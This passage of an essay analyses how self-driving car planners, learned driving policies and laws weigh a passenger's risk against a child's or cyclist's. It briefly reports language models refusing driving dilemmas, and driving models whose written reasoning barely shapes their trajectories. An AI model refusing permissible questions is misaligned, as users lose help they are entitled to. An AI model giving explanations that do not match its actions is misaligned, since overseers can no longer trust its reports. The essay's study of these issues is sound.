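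Suppose the planner puts the passenger first but, to keep trivial differences from deciding the choice, treats any manoeuvre within 0.005 of the lowest passenger risk as equally good. A and C now tie. If the next criterion is the total risk to everyone else, C wins with 0.07 against 0.09, so the tolerance has sent the car towards the cyclist.

| Tolerance on the passenger's risk | Tied on the first aim | Choice |
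|---|---|---|
| Below 0.001 | A only | A |
| From 0.001 to just below 0.035 | A and C | C |
| 0.035 or more | A, B and C | B |

Moderate weights for the passenger had the same effect. Putting uninvolved people second in the ranking would restore A in the middle row.

A tolerance can also make preferences go round in a circle. Imagine three paths with these risks:

| Path | Passenger | Child |
|---|---|---|
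| X | 0.001 | 0.09 |
| Y | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| Z | 0.009 | 0.01 |

If differences below 0.005 in the passenger's risk don't count, Y beats X because it is better for the child, and Z beats Y for the same reason. But X beats Z, because the passenger's risk is 0.008 lower on X. A planner that compared paths in pairs could choose any of the three, depending on which pair it compared first.

Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, avoids this by giving each rule a fixed threshold γ and counting only the risk above it:

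$$e(u) = \max\{\rho(u) - \gamma,\ 0\}$$

Here ρ is a measure of risk, such as the average outcome, the worst outcome or the average of the worst few per cent of outcomes. With a threshold of 0.005 for the passenger's risk, X and Y tie and Z is worse, so Y is chosen because it is less risky for the child than X. Wongpiromsarn proves that thresholds of this kind can never produce a circular ranking.

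The measure and the threshold can still determine the result. In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car travelling at 15 m/s approaches people on the pavement 25 metres ahead. The chance that someone steps into the road is 0.1% if the car keeps its speed, 1% if it slows gently and 2% if it brakes hard, because some pedestrians take slowing as a sign that the car is giving way. Avoiding pedestrians is the top rule, and the square of the impact speed measures how badly the car violates it. On average, the violation is nearly eight times as large if the car slows gently as if it keeps its speed.

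If the top rule allows a 0.1% chance of a collision, the car drives on. If it allows only a smaller chance, the car either stops or moves a metre to the side, depending on the threshold for leaving the lane. If choices are judged by their worst outcome, slowing gently is best at some thresholds. The ranking of the rules is the same in all these cases, so no one could predict what the car would do from the ranking alone.

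*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) extends the method to cases where no option meets a threshold. The planner then minimises the excess over the threshold, one rule at a time in ranked order. In the street scene, with a limit of 0.005 for everyone and the passenger ranked last, the planner eliminates C because of the cyclist's excess, then A because of the child's, and chooses B. If the passenger ranks second, it chooses A. Because the ranking still determines the choice when a limit cannot be met, the planner no longer needs a separate procedure that might contradict the ranking.

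Comparing three manoeuvres in order takes almost no time, but searching a continuous range of paths takes longer. *Approximate solutions to games of ordered preference* (2025) reports that the computation required has limited the use of ranked preferences in real-time systems, and presents a faster approximation that may be practical on the road. Wongpiromsarn's algorithm can stop whenever its time runs out and return a plan with a proven limit on how far it is from the best one. Wongpiromsarn tested it on a simulated motorway merge, with rules on collisions, forcing the driver behind to brake, following distance and comfort. *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (2026) cites another controller, from July 2026, designed to follow a rulebook in real time.

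### What a regulator could check

A company that uses a weighted sum can publish its weights. A regulator can use them to work out how much risk the car will impose on others to protect the customer, but not who will bear that risk. A ranking that puts uninvolved people first does show who will bear it, in words that people can debate without any mathematics.

Rankings also make individual decisions easier to explain. Wongpiromsarn shows that if a rejected trajectory was better on some rule, the chosen one must have been better on another rule that ranks no lower. Under the first ranking in the street scene, a log could record that the car rejected C because it endangered the cyclist, and A because the child's risk was 0.09 instead of 0.01. But if the passenger came first, the log would record that the car rejected C because the passenger's risk was 0.002 instead of 0.001. That explanation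 would be accurate but would omit the child's risk, which a weighted sum would at least have to include.

The form of the code also doesn't reliably show how strictly a vehicle ranks its aims. The same kind of weighted formula can allow almost any trade between aims or almost none, and slack variables can make an apparently strict rule behave like a weight. *Optimization of Rulebooks via Asymptotically Representing Lexicographic Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) presents a cost function that approaches a strict ranking. Ordinary weights can do this too if they are large enough. If each aim is scored from 0 to 1, an aim's weight must be more than 1,000 times as large as a lower aim's for a difference of 0.001 on the higher aim to outweigh any possible difference on the lower one. Smaller differences need proportionally larger weights.

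A regulator would learn more by asking for the ranking, the tolerances and the fallback together, then testing the planner on scenes while changing one number at a time. In the street scene, as the passenger's tolerance rises from 0 to 0.04, the car's choice would change from braking to steering at the cyclist, and then to hitting the van.

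## Driving policies learned from data

External testing matters even more when nobody has written down whose safety comes first. Many newer cars rely on a learned policy, a trained network that chooses the car's movements. How the network weighs a child's safety against the occupants' depends on the examples or rewards engineers used to train it.

### Copying human drivers

In imitation learning, engineers collect recordings of people driving and adjust the network until its output matches what the drivers did. A simple version minimises the average squared gap:

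$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \lVert \pi_\theta(s_k) - a_k \rVert^2$$

Here s_k is a recorded situation, a_k is what the driver did in it, and π_θ(s_k) is what the network would do. The formula has no term for anyone's safety, so the policy protects a child about as well as the recorded drivers did.

Tesla's head of AI, Elluswamy, regards this as a strength. In *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future* (2025), he describes a large puddle on a two-way road. Going around it means entering the oncoming lane, and he thinks it would be very hard to write a formula that weighs the puddle against that risk. A person can see at once that the lane is empty. In a post quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, he calls such choices "mini-trolley problems" and argues that robots trained on human data learn human values.

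That is plausible for puddles, which drivers have time to think about. In the street scene they would react by reflex, so a recording of what they did would not show what they would approve of. Every recorded driver was also an occupant of the car. If people tend to steer away from whatever threatens them, the network will learn to do the same, and a driverless taxi will give its passenger priority even though nobody decided that it should.

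Copying human drivers can also produce a manoeuvre that none of them chose. If half the drivers steered left around an obstacle and half steered right, a policy that minimises the squared difference between its steering and theirs drives straight into it. Developers can avoid this by training the network to propose several trajectories, but then they need a rule for choosing among them.

Elluswamy estimates that Tesla's cars produce 500 years of driving every day, most of it dull, and the company uses automatic triggers to pick out rare events for training. The engineers who set those triggers influence how much the network learns from near misses with children.

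### What a reward implies

In reinforcement learning, the policy tries actions, usually in simulation, and training makes higher-reward actions more likely. The reward often combines several aims. For example, *Reliable Policy Transfer for Safety-Aware End-to-End Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning* rewards safety, progress and comfort.

Suppose a policy loses 1 point for each second of delay and 1,000 points for hitting a pedestrian. Letting a pedestrian cross first takes t seconds and lowers the chance of hitting them by Δp. The policy waits only if

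$$1000\,\Delta p > t$$

Suppose a driving policy loses 1,000 points in training for hitting someone and one point for each second of delay. One second then counts as much as a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting someone, so the car will wait five seconds only if that lowers the chance by more than 0.5 percentage points. With a collision penalty of a million points, the threshold falls to 0.0005 percentage points. The two penalties set this trade-off even if the designer thought only about making the car drive well. If the collision penalty is very large, however, the policy may learn that the safest thing is not to move.

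### A policy trained under a risk limit

Li and Okhrin's *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) keeps the reward for driving but puts a separate limit on risk. The details below are from the version titled *Learning to Drive Ethically*.

The system has two layers. In the upper layer, a learned policy chooses a target speed, a sideways position and a planning time of up to two seconds. In the lower layer, conventional control software draws a smooth path to that target and follows it. The policy has a memory of recent moments, so it can account for how other road users have been moving.

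For each possible collision, the system uses the Munich harm formula to calculate one risk for the car and one for the other party. It estimates the probability of a collision more crudely than Munich does, setting it to zero if the two most likely paths don't overlap. In the street scene, the cyclist would therefore count as perfectly safe even if the car were expected to miss by only a few centimetres. The system also uses the real recorded movements of pedestrians and cyclists, with some noise added, which a car on the road could not know in advance.

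In "ethical" mode, the risk cost combines average risk, equality and worst harm in equal parts. In "selfish" mode, it includes only the risk to the car. Training then solves

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \left[J(\pi) - \lambda\,(D(\pi) - \eta)\right]$$

where J is the expected reward, D the expected total risk cost and η the limit. The multiplier λ rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls when it is below. It acts as an exchange rate between reward and risk, but training sets it instead of the designer.

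The rewards show why a limit is needed. The policy earns 25 points for arriving and loses 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, 15 for leaving the road, and 10 for hitting a vehicle. If only these points counted, the policy would score higher on average by taking a 60% chance of hitting a pedestrian on the way to its destination than by stopping and never arriving, because 0.4 × 25 − 0.6 × 15 is 1 point and stopping earns none.

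If the same penalties apply to the street scene and either swerve leaves a 0.1 chance of hitting the child, the expected loss is 13.5 points for braking, 10.5 for steering into the van and 6 for steering into the cyclist's lane. Endangering the cyclist therefore has the lowest loss under the reward alone, because the reward penalises collisions regardless of how badly they hurt anyone. The ethical risk cost is lowest for steering into the van, but on these rough figures it outweighs the reward only if λ is above about 11.

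High risks are rare in recorded traffic, so a policy that learned equally from every moment would learn little about them. The system stores past moments and learns most often from those where its predictions of reward or risk were furthest off. The larger of the two errors gets more weight, up to five times as much as the other.

Li and Okhrin trained each policy for 1.5 million steps of a tenth of a second, or about 42 hours of driving, in 1,300 scenarios that Waymo had recorded in American cities. They tested it on 75 others. For comparison, they removed the special replay, the memory or the separate limit, and also trained a standard policy with no risk cost. With the strictest limit, 0.6, the average risks were:

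| Policy | Mode | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Ethical | 0.029 | 0.071 |
| Full system | Selfish | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Without special replay | Ethical | 0.049 | 0.165 |
| Without special replay | Selfish | 0.044 | 0.154 |
| Without memory | Ethical | 0.046 | 0.213 |
| Without memory | Selfish | 0.044 | 0.158 |
| Risk cost inside the reward, no limit | Ethical | 0.045 | 0.158 |
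| Risk cost inside the reward, no limit | Selfish | 0.040 | 0.164 |
| Standard | – | 0.082 | 0.398 |

The full ethical system cut the risk to others by 82% compared with the standard policy, but the selfish one still cut it by 75%, so most of the benefit came from considering risk at all, as with the Munich planner. The gap between the two modes, 0.028, is small compared with the standard deviations of about 0.07.

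The limit may explain part of that gap. The ethical cost has more terms, including worst harm, so a limit of 0.6 probably forces more caution in the ethical mode. Without the replay or the memory, the ethical policies put other people at more risk than the selfish ones did. Including other people's risk in the cost therefore doesn't guarantee that the trained policy will put them at less risk.

The detailed examples come from everyday traffic. The standard policy squeezed past a cyclist beside dense oncoming traffic, while the full ethical system stayed behind the cyclist. At a junction where the car had right of way, the standard policy hit a vehicle turning into its path, while the full system let that vehicle go first. These are improvements, but none of the examples involves a choice between the passenger and a child.

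### What developers disclose

Waymo also uses reinforcement learning in simulation, where its driving model receives rewards and penalties. Another model, the Critic, searches for poor driving on real roads, and Waymo trains on improved versions of those events. According to Waymo, the Critic evaluates safety, compliance with traffic law, smooth turning and comfortable braking. A reward that combines such aims needs a weight for each, and Waymo does not give these weights in its posts.

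Waymo first trains large models that are too slow to run in a car, then trains smaller ones to reproduce their behaviour. A priority the large model has learned affects the car's driving only if the smaller model reproduces it, which is least certain in rare situations. The separate validation layer then checks the smaller model's trajectories. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, warns that relying on a single end-to-end system introduces risks, because even the best models hallucinate and a car can't undo an error and try again.

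Tesla has chosen a single network. Elluswamy mentioned no separate safety layer in a 2025 talk, though Tesla may have one. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026) describes how engineers replay old failures before a release, using a simulator that generates video for all eight cameras. In one of these failures, a car had driven too close to someone walking a dog. In the replay, the newer network kept further away.

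Neither company says in these posts and talks whether occupants or people outside the car come first when every path is dangerous. They may have no explicit rule. For Waymo, the answer could also depend on what the car does after the validation layer rejects every trajectory, which a description of the learned model would not cover.

### Asking language models

Several research teams have tested language models on driving dilemmas, partly because carmakers are adding such models to their systems. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) tested 52 models on between 5,000 and 50,000 Moral Machine-style dilemmas each. The scores below measure the preference for pedestrians over passengers, and a negative score favours passengers.

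| Respondent | Score |
|---|---|
| Moral Machine participants | 0.1 |
| GPT-4 | 0.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | −0.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, version 001 | −0.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, version 002 | 0.7 |

The share of choices favouring pedestrians rose from about 15% to 85% between two versions of the same Gemini model. Newer models have since replaced these, but the reversal shows that one version's answers may be a poor guide to the next version's.

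*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) compared 75 model configurations and found that larger ones gave more human-like answers. A model ten times as large was only about 21% closer to the human averages. At that rate, halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times as large. Being closer isn't always better, because the human averages include a preference for people of high status, so a model that ignored status would score as less human-like.

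The way a question is asked affects a model's answer. In tests for *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), models often refused to answer such dilemmas. *SimBench* (2025) tells the model that it is a user of the Moral Machine website, so the model's answer is a guess about what people would choose.

Even a sincere and stable answer might not predict how a car would drive. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four driving models that write out their reasoning before producing a trajectory. They changed the meaning of that reasoning, for example from stopping for a pedestrian to carrying on because the way was clear, and subtracted the effect of a paraphrase that kept the meaning the same. Changing the meaning altered the trajectories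 much less than blanking out the camera images did. Blanking the images is a drastic change, so a comparatively small shift could still matter to someone standing close to the car.

*CausalDriveBench* (2026) found that instructions to brake hard, turn or accelerate produced nearly identical trajectories in the same scene when the model had camera images or a record of the car's recent movement. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, warns that a model can answer a question about a scene correctly and still plan an unsafe trajectory.

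*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers some evidence on the other side, arguing that language models' explanations of themselves help to predict their behaviour. Its tests include Moral Machine questions, but the behaviour there is a written choice between two cases, which is much closer to the explanation than steering is. Elluswamy says that engineers can ask Tesla's network in plain language why it made a decision. Manalu and colleagues did not test that network, but their results are a good reason to check such explanations against what the car does.

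### Working out priorities from behaviour

An outsider with access to a simulator can skip the questions and look for the point at which the car changes its mind. In the street scene, a tester could block the cyclist's lane, leaving only braking and the van, and then make the collision with the van gradually more dangerous for the passenger. If the planner behaves as though it were adding weighted risks, it switches to braking when

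$$w = \frac{\text{risk removed from the child}}{\text{risk added to the passenger}}$$

where w is the passenger's weight relative to the child's. Hitting the van removes 0.08 from the child's risk. A car that switches when the passenger's added risk reaches 0.04 is therefore treating the passenger's risk as twice as important. Repeating the test with an adult in the road would show whether the child's age matters.

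*Inverse reinforcement learning*, reviewed in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), does something similar on a larger scale by searching for a reward that would explain the observed behaviour. The answer isn't unique, because many rewards lead to the same behaviour. Li and Okhrin's selfish and ethical policies also behaved alike in much of their testing, so to tell them apart, an observer would need many scenes in which the two objectives lead to different actions.

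A tester can also mistake an error in the car's risk estimates for a priority. Suppose the car gives both people equal weight but underestimates the danger to the child, estimating that hitting the van would reduce her risk by only 0.04. It will switch at the same point as before, and the tester will wrongly conclude that it gives the passenger's safety twice the weight of the child's. A car that fails to detect the child will seem to give her no weight. Testers can partly distinguish estimation errors from priorities if the developer lets them see the car's risk estimates, but a single end-to-end network may not produce any.

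The switching point may also differ in other scenes. No formula forces a learned policy to treat similar scenes alike, so it may respond differently if the van is white or the child is carrying an umbrella. Generated video may also lack details that the network relies on in a real street. The test has to include any separate safety layer, since that layer may override the learned policy in these emergencies. Testers would have to repeat the test after every software update.

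## What the law allows a vehicle to weigh

German and European Union law directly address whether a car may give extra weight to its passenger's risk, for example by counting it twice. A United Nations regulation limits when a car may steer out of its lane. Britain and the United States have no comparable rules on whom a car should protect.

### Germany: life first, and no ranking of people

In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. The rules put human life before animals and property. In an unavoidable accident, the software may not distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental constitution. The rules also forbid offsetting victims against one another, although the commission thought that programming cars in general to cause fewer injuries might be justifiable. Those who create the risks of traffic may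 not sacrifice people who are not involved.

The last rule counts against steering into the cyclist's lane (C), but it doesn't define who is uninvolved, and a cyclist riding in traffic is less clearly uninvolved than someone on the pavement. The two rules about victims are also hard to combine. A planner that minimises total risk makes injuries rarer, but it does so by weighing one person's risk against another's. The commission's members did not fully agree on this point, and they doubted that anyone could standardise a true choice between one life and another.

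Their caution has a legal background. In 2006 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, because the state may not kill innocent passengers to save people on the ground. Steering into the van (B) is very different, since it gives the passenger only a 3.6% chance of serious injury.

Parliament turned part of the code into law in 2021. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act requires a driverless vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions, which Hölzer gives in an unofficial translation:

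- its design aims to avoid and reduce harm;
- if it must harm one legally protected interest or another, it considers their importance, with human life as the highest priority;
- if human life is at stake either way, it does not weigh people further by personal characteristics.

The Act leaves out the commission's ban on offsetting victims against one another and its rule about uninvolved people. For an empty taxi, the second condition clearly favours hitting the van over braking towards the child (A), because hitting the van would damage only property.

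The law is less clear when a passenger is on board. German law treats life and bodily integrity as separate interests. If braking might kill the child and hitting the van could at worst break the passenger's arm, the Act favours hitting the van. But both manoeuvres carry some chance of death and a larger chance of injury, and the Act does not specify how small a chance of death has to be before a likely injury outweighs it. The Munich harm score doesn't resolve this because it doesn't separate deaths from other serious injuries, so a company that used it could not show from its figures that it puts life first.

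### The European Union: people outside the car

The main EU text is *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, which sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles. It covers vehicles that carry passengers or goods within a predefined area, vehicles that run between fixed points, and automated valet parking. A driverless taxi in the street scene would fall into the first category.

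Its annex requires the system to detect the risk of a collision and brake or steer to minimise risks to occupants and other road users. Like the German Act, it forbids weighting by personal characteristics when human life is at risk either way. It adds a rule, absent from the German Act, that protecting human life outside the vehicle "shall not be subordinated" to protecting human life inside it.

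That appears to rule out every setting on the egoistic half of the ethical knob, as well as the passenger weight of 2 that sent the car towards the cyclist. Equal weights comply, and a planner that uses the passenger's safety only to break ties between paths that are equally safe for everyone outside the car also complies.

No matching rule prevents occupants from being ranked below people outside the vehicle, although the duty to minimise risk covers occupants too. The annex also recommends that the avoidance strategy take account of how vulnerable road users are, using "should" where the surrounding rules use "shall". A planner that estimates greater harm to pedestrians than to belted passengers arguably does this already.

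It is less certain whether "subordinated" refers to a car's priorities or to the results. In the street scene, a car that always brakes in its lane leaves the child with a risk of 0.09 and the passenger with 0.001. Those are the same risks as if someone had ranked the passenger above the child, though nobody did. Such a car might break the rule if the rule concerns results. The more natural reading is that it concerns priorities, because the rule appears among the design requirements for approval.

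Without this rule, the rest of the regulation would do little to stop a company from shifting risk from occupants to people outside the vehicle. The European Commission defines unreasonable risk as an "overall level of risk" for occupants and other road users above that of a comparable manually driven vehicle. A fleet could stay within that limit by making its passengers much safer and pedestrians slightly less safe.

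The European Commission has since amended the regulation through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which took effect on 24 March 2026. According to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026), the amendment adds provisions for automated valet parking and lifts the limit on how many such vehicles a maker can have approved.

### When a car may leave its lane

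*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), on automated lane keeping, sets more detailed conditions for steering. It applies at speeds up to 130 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. A driver has to be available to take over. The street scene is outside its scope, so the regulation applies to it only by analogy.

The analogy is still useful, even though lane-keeping systems of this kind are at Level 3 of the usual scale of automation and a driverless taxi is at Level 4. *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* explains that the levels reflect how much a driver is involved, not how sophisticated the technology is. Hölzer argues that the difference hardly matters in an emergency, because asking a driver to take over moments before a collision is pointless. He also expects the rules for lower levels to shape how driverless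 vehicles develop.

Under the regulation, a collision risk is imminent if braking at less than 5 m/s² can't avoid it. Stopping within 12 metres from 50 km/h takes about 8 m/s² even with no reaction time, so the child's appearance qualifies. The car must then make an emergency manoeuvre. It brakes as hard as necessary and may also steer, but it may cross a lane marking only under further conditions, set out in paragraph 5.3.5:

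- crossing has to be at least as safe for the occupants and other road users as braking;
- the car needs enough information about what is in front of it, beside it and behind it;
- it must not cause a collision with another vehicle or road user in its predicted path;
- it must not force a vehicle in the other lane to brake unmanageably.

The car should also aim to stay in its lane if the danger was within range of its sensors before it became imminent. The child was behind the van, so that does not apply here.

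#### What "at least as safe" means

The first condition gives different answers depending on how one counts:

| Way of counting | B: van | C: cyclist's lane |
|---|---|---|
| Add everyone's risk | Passes (0.046 against 0.091) | Passes (0.072 against 0.091) |
| Take the highest risk to any one person | Passes (0.036 against 0.09) | Passes (0.06 against 0.09) |
| Compare occupants and outsiders as two groups | Fails for the passenger | Fails for the passenger |
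| Compare each person singly | Fails for the passenger | Fails for the passenger and the cyclist |

The wording of the regulations gives some support for adding the risks together. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, point out that neither this regulation nor the EU one defines risk or safety. Both define only "unreasonable" risk, and they define it by its overall level, which suggests a total. But the condition names occupants and other road users separately, and a passenger whose risk has risen from 0.001 to 0.036 would not call the manoeuvre "at least as safe".

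In the comparison of the two groups, C fails only because it raises the passenger's risk by 0.001, far less than any error in the estimate. If a manufacturer ignored differences below 0.005, B would still fail but C would pass, because the child's lower risk would offset the cyclist's new risk when outsiders are counted as one group. The first condition therefore doesn't reliably protect the cyclist.

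#### The ban on causing another collision

The third condition does protect the cyclist. The regulation does not set the probability at which a car counts as causing a collision, but a 30% chance is surely too high, and the cyclist might also have to brake or swerve in a panic. The condition therefore rules out C, and would do so even if there were five children in the road, although many philosophers would let a driver turn in that case.

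B appears to fail too, because the car has a 90% chance of hitting the van, and a parked van is a vehicle even when empty. The regulation was written for motorways, where other vehicles nearly always have people inside, so treating every vehicle alike makes sense there. On a residential street it produces some strange distinctions. A builder's skip is neither a vehicle nor a road user, so this condition would not stop the car from steering into a skip in the same place, even at the same speed and with the same danger to the passenger. And if no painted line separates the van from the car's lane, steering into it may not count as crossing a lane marking, so none of these conditions would apply.

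With B and C excluded, the car has to brake in its lane, which carries the highest total risk of the three manoeuvres in the illustrative figures.

### Braking by default

Hölzer thinks this is the right result for driverless cars in general. He argues that evasive steering is legitimate only if the system can reliably estimate the risk it adds and establish that this risk is acceptable. It rarely can, because other road users may react unpredictably and the system may not detect some of them. Leaving the road is worse, because the car may meet unknown surfaces and obstacles or roll over. He reads the German Act as setting a similar requirement, since a manoeuvre can't be said to reduce harm if the car can't predict its outcome. He concludes that braking should be the default "until such uncertainties can be adequately managed".

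Hölzer wrote the article as a doctoral candidate in Hamburg and states that the views are his own, not necessarily those of his employer, Mercedes-Benz. But a braking default would suit a carmaker. Braking is simpler to build and test than steering, and probably easier for a company to defend in court. In the street scene it is also the safest choice for the customer. These advantages are a reason to test the argument on a case that does not favour it, though they do not make it wrong.

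Suppose there is no van and no cyclist, and the sensors have a clear view of an empty oncoming lane. A child steps out 12 metres ahead, but only far enough to be in line with one headlight, so the car would miss her by moving 0.8 metres sideways. After the 0.2-second delay it has about two thirds of a second before it reaches her. The sideways acceleration it needs is

$$a = \frac{2 \times 0.8}{0.66^2} \approx 3.7 \text{ m/s}^2$$

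which is less than half of the 8 m/s² of grip assumed earlier. In principle about 7 m/s² is left for braking. (A real car needs a moment to build up the turn, but braking also gives it more time.) If it only brakes, it hits the child at 24 km/h. If it also steers, it probably misses her, and nobody else is in danger.

Here a strict braking rule would injure a child for no benefit. It would also go against Regulation 157, applied by analogy, which requires a car to avoid any collision it can safely avoid without causing another. The manoeuvre passes the "at least as safe" test on every way of counting, except for a trivial added risk to the passenger from the turn.

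Hölzer's qualification leaves room for this, since the uncertainty is manageable when the lane is visibly empty. His closing principle, that braking "must be the default response", is easier to misread as an absolute rule. His view is most convincing as a presumption that the car should brake unless it has good evidence that steering is safer and endangers nobody new. In the original street scene, the car lacks that evidence because it may not be able to swerve far enough to miss the child.

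Unless the presumption comes with some pressure, companies may never develop the steering that would rebut it. Regulation 157 offers models of human drivers as guidance for emergencies, but these models only brake, so a system that never steers can match them. In CarsGuide's *The biggest issue facing future cars*, a Mercedes representative describes how lawyers, ethicists and insurers review new functions before launch. The article cites the company's Evasive Steering Assist as one function that their feedback stopped or greatly altered.

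### New global rules

A newer UN regulation will apply specifically to driverless vehicles. A UN vehicle-standards forum approved it in June 2026, with common safety requirements and a shared method for validating vehicles (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). It was not yet in force in early December 2026. The Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July, and it counts as adopted unless enough countries object within six months of being notified (United Nations, 2026), so it could enter into force in late January 2027 at the earliest. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), which tracks such rules, lists it as Regulation 185, covering cars, buses and lorries.

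GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a parallel proposal for a global technical regulation. A manufacturer would have to run a safety management system, test its vehicles in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and keep monitoring them after launch. It would also have to write a safety case, a documented argument that the system can drive safely. The safety case could be a good place to disclose how a planner treats people inside and outside the car, if regulators asked for that.

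### Britain and the United States

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the government to authorise vehicles that can drive themselves safely and legally. Ministers must publish a statement of safety principles to guide these decisions. They must write the principles so that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and so that roads in Great Britain become safer overall. In 2025 the government asked for evidence on what the statement should contain, and it planned to have the Act fully in force in the second half of 2027.

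Neither aim determines who should bear the risk in an emergency. A careful and competent driver is a good benchmark for decisions such as how fast to pass a parked van. But even a careful driver acts by reflex when there is half a second to choose between a child and a passenger, so the benchmark is a poor guide to that choice. The second aim concerns total harm, so cars that saved many occupants and killed a few more pedestrians could meet it, unless the statement itself limits how risk may shift between groups.

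In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and courts judge a design after a crash, mostly under state law. In a negligence claim, the injured person must show that the company did not take reasonable care. Many states make allowances for a driver who faces a sudden emergency, but a company that had months to design its response would have trouble arguing that the emergency was sudden.

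Under product liability law in many states, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk of harm. Injured bystanders can generally sue, as customers can. If the car brakes and hits the child, her lawyers can point to software that would have steered into the van and roughly halved the total risk, but if it steers into the van, the passenger's lawyers can point to software that would have braked and left their client almost unhurt.

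On these figures, the child's lawyers have the better argument, because the alternative design they propose would lower the total risk, while the one the passenger's lawyers propose would raise it. But a jury would hear about one injured person at a time, and would have to decide whether the swerve could have worked. A company can't be sure of avoiding liability with either design.

In 2016 the national road-safety agency, NHTSA, asked developers to address ethical considerations, and mentioned conflicts in which protecting one person endangers another. Its 2017 guidance left out ethical considerations. More recent proposals concern general oversight of the vehicles. In January 2025 the agency proposed AV STEP, a voluntary national programme under which developers would accept more oversight. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a House bill, would require developers to prepare a safety case. Unless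 such proposals add a rule on distributing risk, American companies will continue to choose their own rules, and courts will decide afterwards whether those rules were acceptable.

### From legal text to code

European companies have more written rules to follow, but these may not constrain them much more. Leon Sütfeld, Joshua Bronson and Lando Kirchmair applied EU and German rules to three traffic scenarios with conflicting ethical, legal and practical claims, in a paper summarised in SAFER's *Automated Vehicle Regulation Needs to Speak to Code, not to Humans* (2025). They conclude that the rules are incomplete and so vague that they "fail to guide or limit automated vehicle behavior in any meaningful way".

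They say this is because legislators write for human readers, who can interpret an abstract phrase when a case arises. For software, someone has to turn that phrase into numbers and logical conditions beforehand. Software also works with probabilities and an incomplete view of the street, which the rules largely ignore. If the regulator doesn't translate the rules for software, the manufacturer will. Sütfeld and colleagues think decisions with such consequences for public safety should not be left to private companies.

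Mercedes-Benz says its specialists in development, law, ethics, product safety and certification translate traffic law into software requirements. This is a sensible way for a company to work, but whatever interpretation they choose goes into every car that runs the software, whereas human drivers each interpret the rules for themselves. bidt, a Bavarian research institute, makes a similar point about how quickly pre-programmed moral decisions spread.

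The ban on subordinating people outside the car rules out a passenger weight of 2, and a regulator who could see the weights would notice the violation without having to interpret anything. But the same priority can enter the calculation elsewhere. For example, a planner that multiplies a child's risk by 1.3 because she is a child breaks the ban on weighting by personal characteristics. It can get the same numbers without breaking the ban by using a more accurate injury curve for children, which puts her harm at 0.13 instead of 0.10. A company could hide a preference for its passenger in the same way, by using a pessimistic injury curve for people inside the car.

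Regulation 157 requires a car to avoid a collision if it can do so "safely", but the meaning of "safe" varies. Nolte and colleagues explain that engineers use it for a tolerably low risk, while everyday English and some German legal writing come closer to meaning no risk at all. Under the engineers' definition, the car must steer around the child when the next lane is empty, but if "safely" means without any risk, it never has to, because every swerve carries some risk.

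Regulation 157 sets the minimum distance to a vehicle ahead at 20.8 metres for a car travelling at 50 km/h, and gives a formula for when the system must avoid a vehicle that cuts in. Both rules are precise enough to program directly. A regulator could be as precise about emergencies by specifying whether "at least as safe" applies to everyone's combined safety or to each person's, how large a difference the planner may ignore, and how likely a collision must be before the planner rules out a manoeuvre.

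Exact numbers would be hard to agree on and could soon be out of date, and a company might design its cars only to pass the test. Hölzer writes that Paulo and Kirchmair want rules that are precise enough to restrain companies' self-interest but leave engineers room to find good technical solutions. Rules could do both by fixing the required outcome in a set of test scenes and letting each company decide how to achieve it. In one scene, the oncoming lane would be empty and the car would have to steer around the child. In another, a cyclist would be in that lane and the car would have to stay out of it.

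## Choosing a speed before anyone is in danger

Both of those tests would begin with the child already in the road. By then the possible outcomes depend mostly on the car's speed, which the planner set while the street ahead looked empty. A test could begin a few seconds earlier, with the child still behind the van, and measure how fast the car approaches.

### What ten kilometres an hour is worth

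The distance a car needs to stop is

$$d = v\rho + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

where v is its speed, ρ the delay before the brakes act and b the braking. With the delay of 0.2 seconds and the braking of 8 m/s² used for the original impact speeds, the car needs 14.8 metres from 50 km/h and 9.9 metres from 40. The child is 12 metres ahead, so at 40 km/h the car stops two metres short of her. It has no reason to steer at the van or the cyclist, and nobody has to decide whose safety comes first.

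| Speed | Stopping distance | Speed on reaching the child | Extra time per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 20.7 m | 42 km/h | −1.2 s |
| 50 km/h | 14.8 m | 24 km/h | 0 |
| 45 km/h | 12.3 m | 7 km/h | 0.8 s |
| 40 km/h | 9.9 m | stops | 1.8 s |
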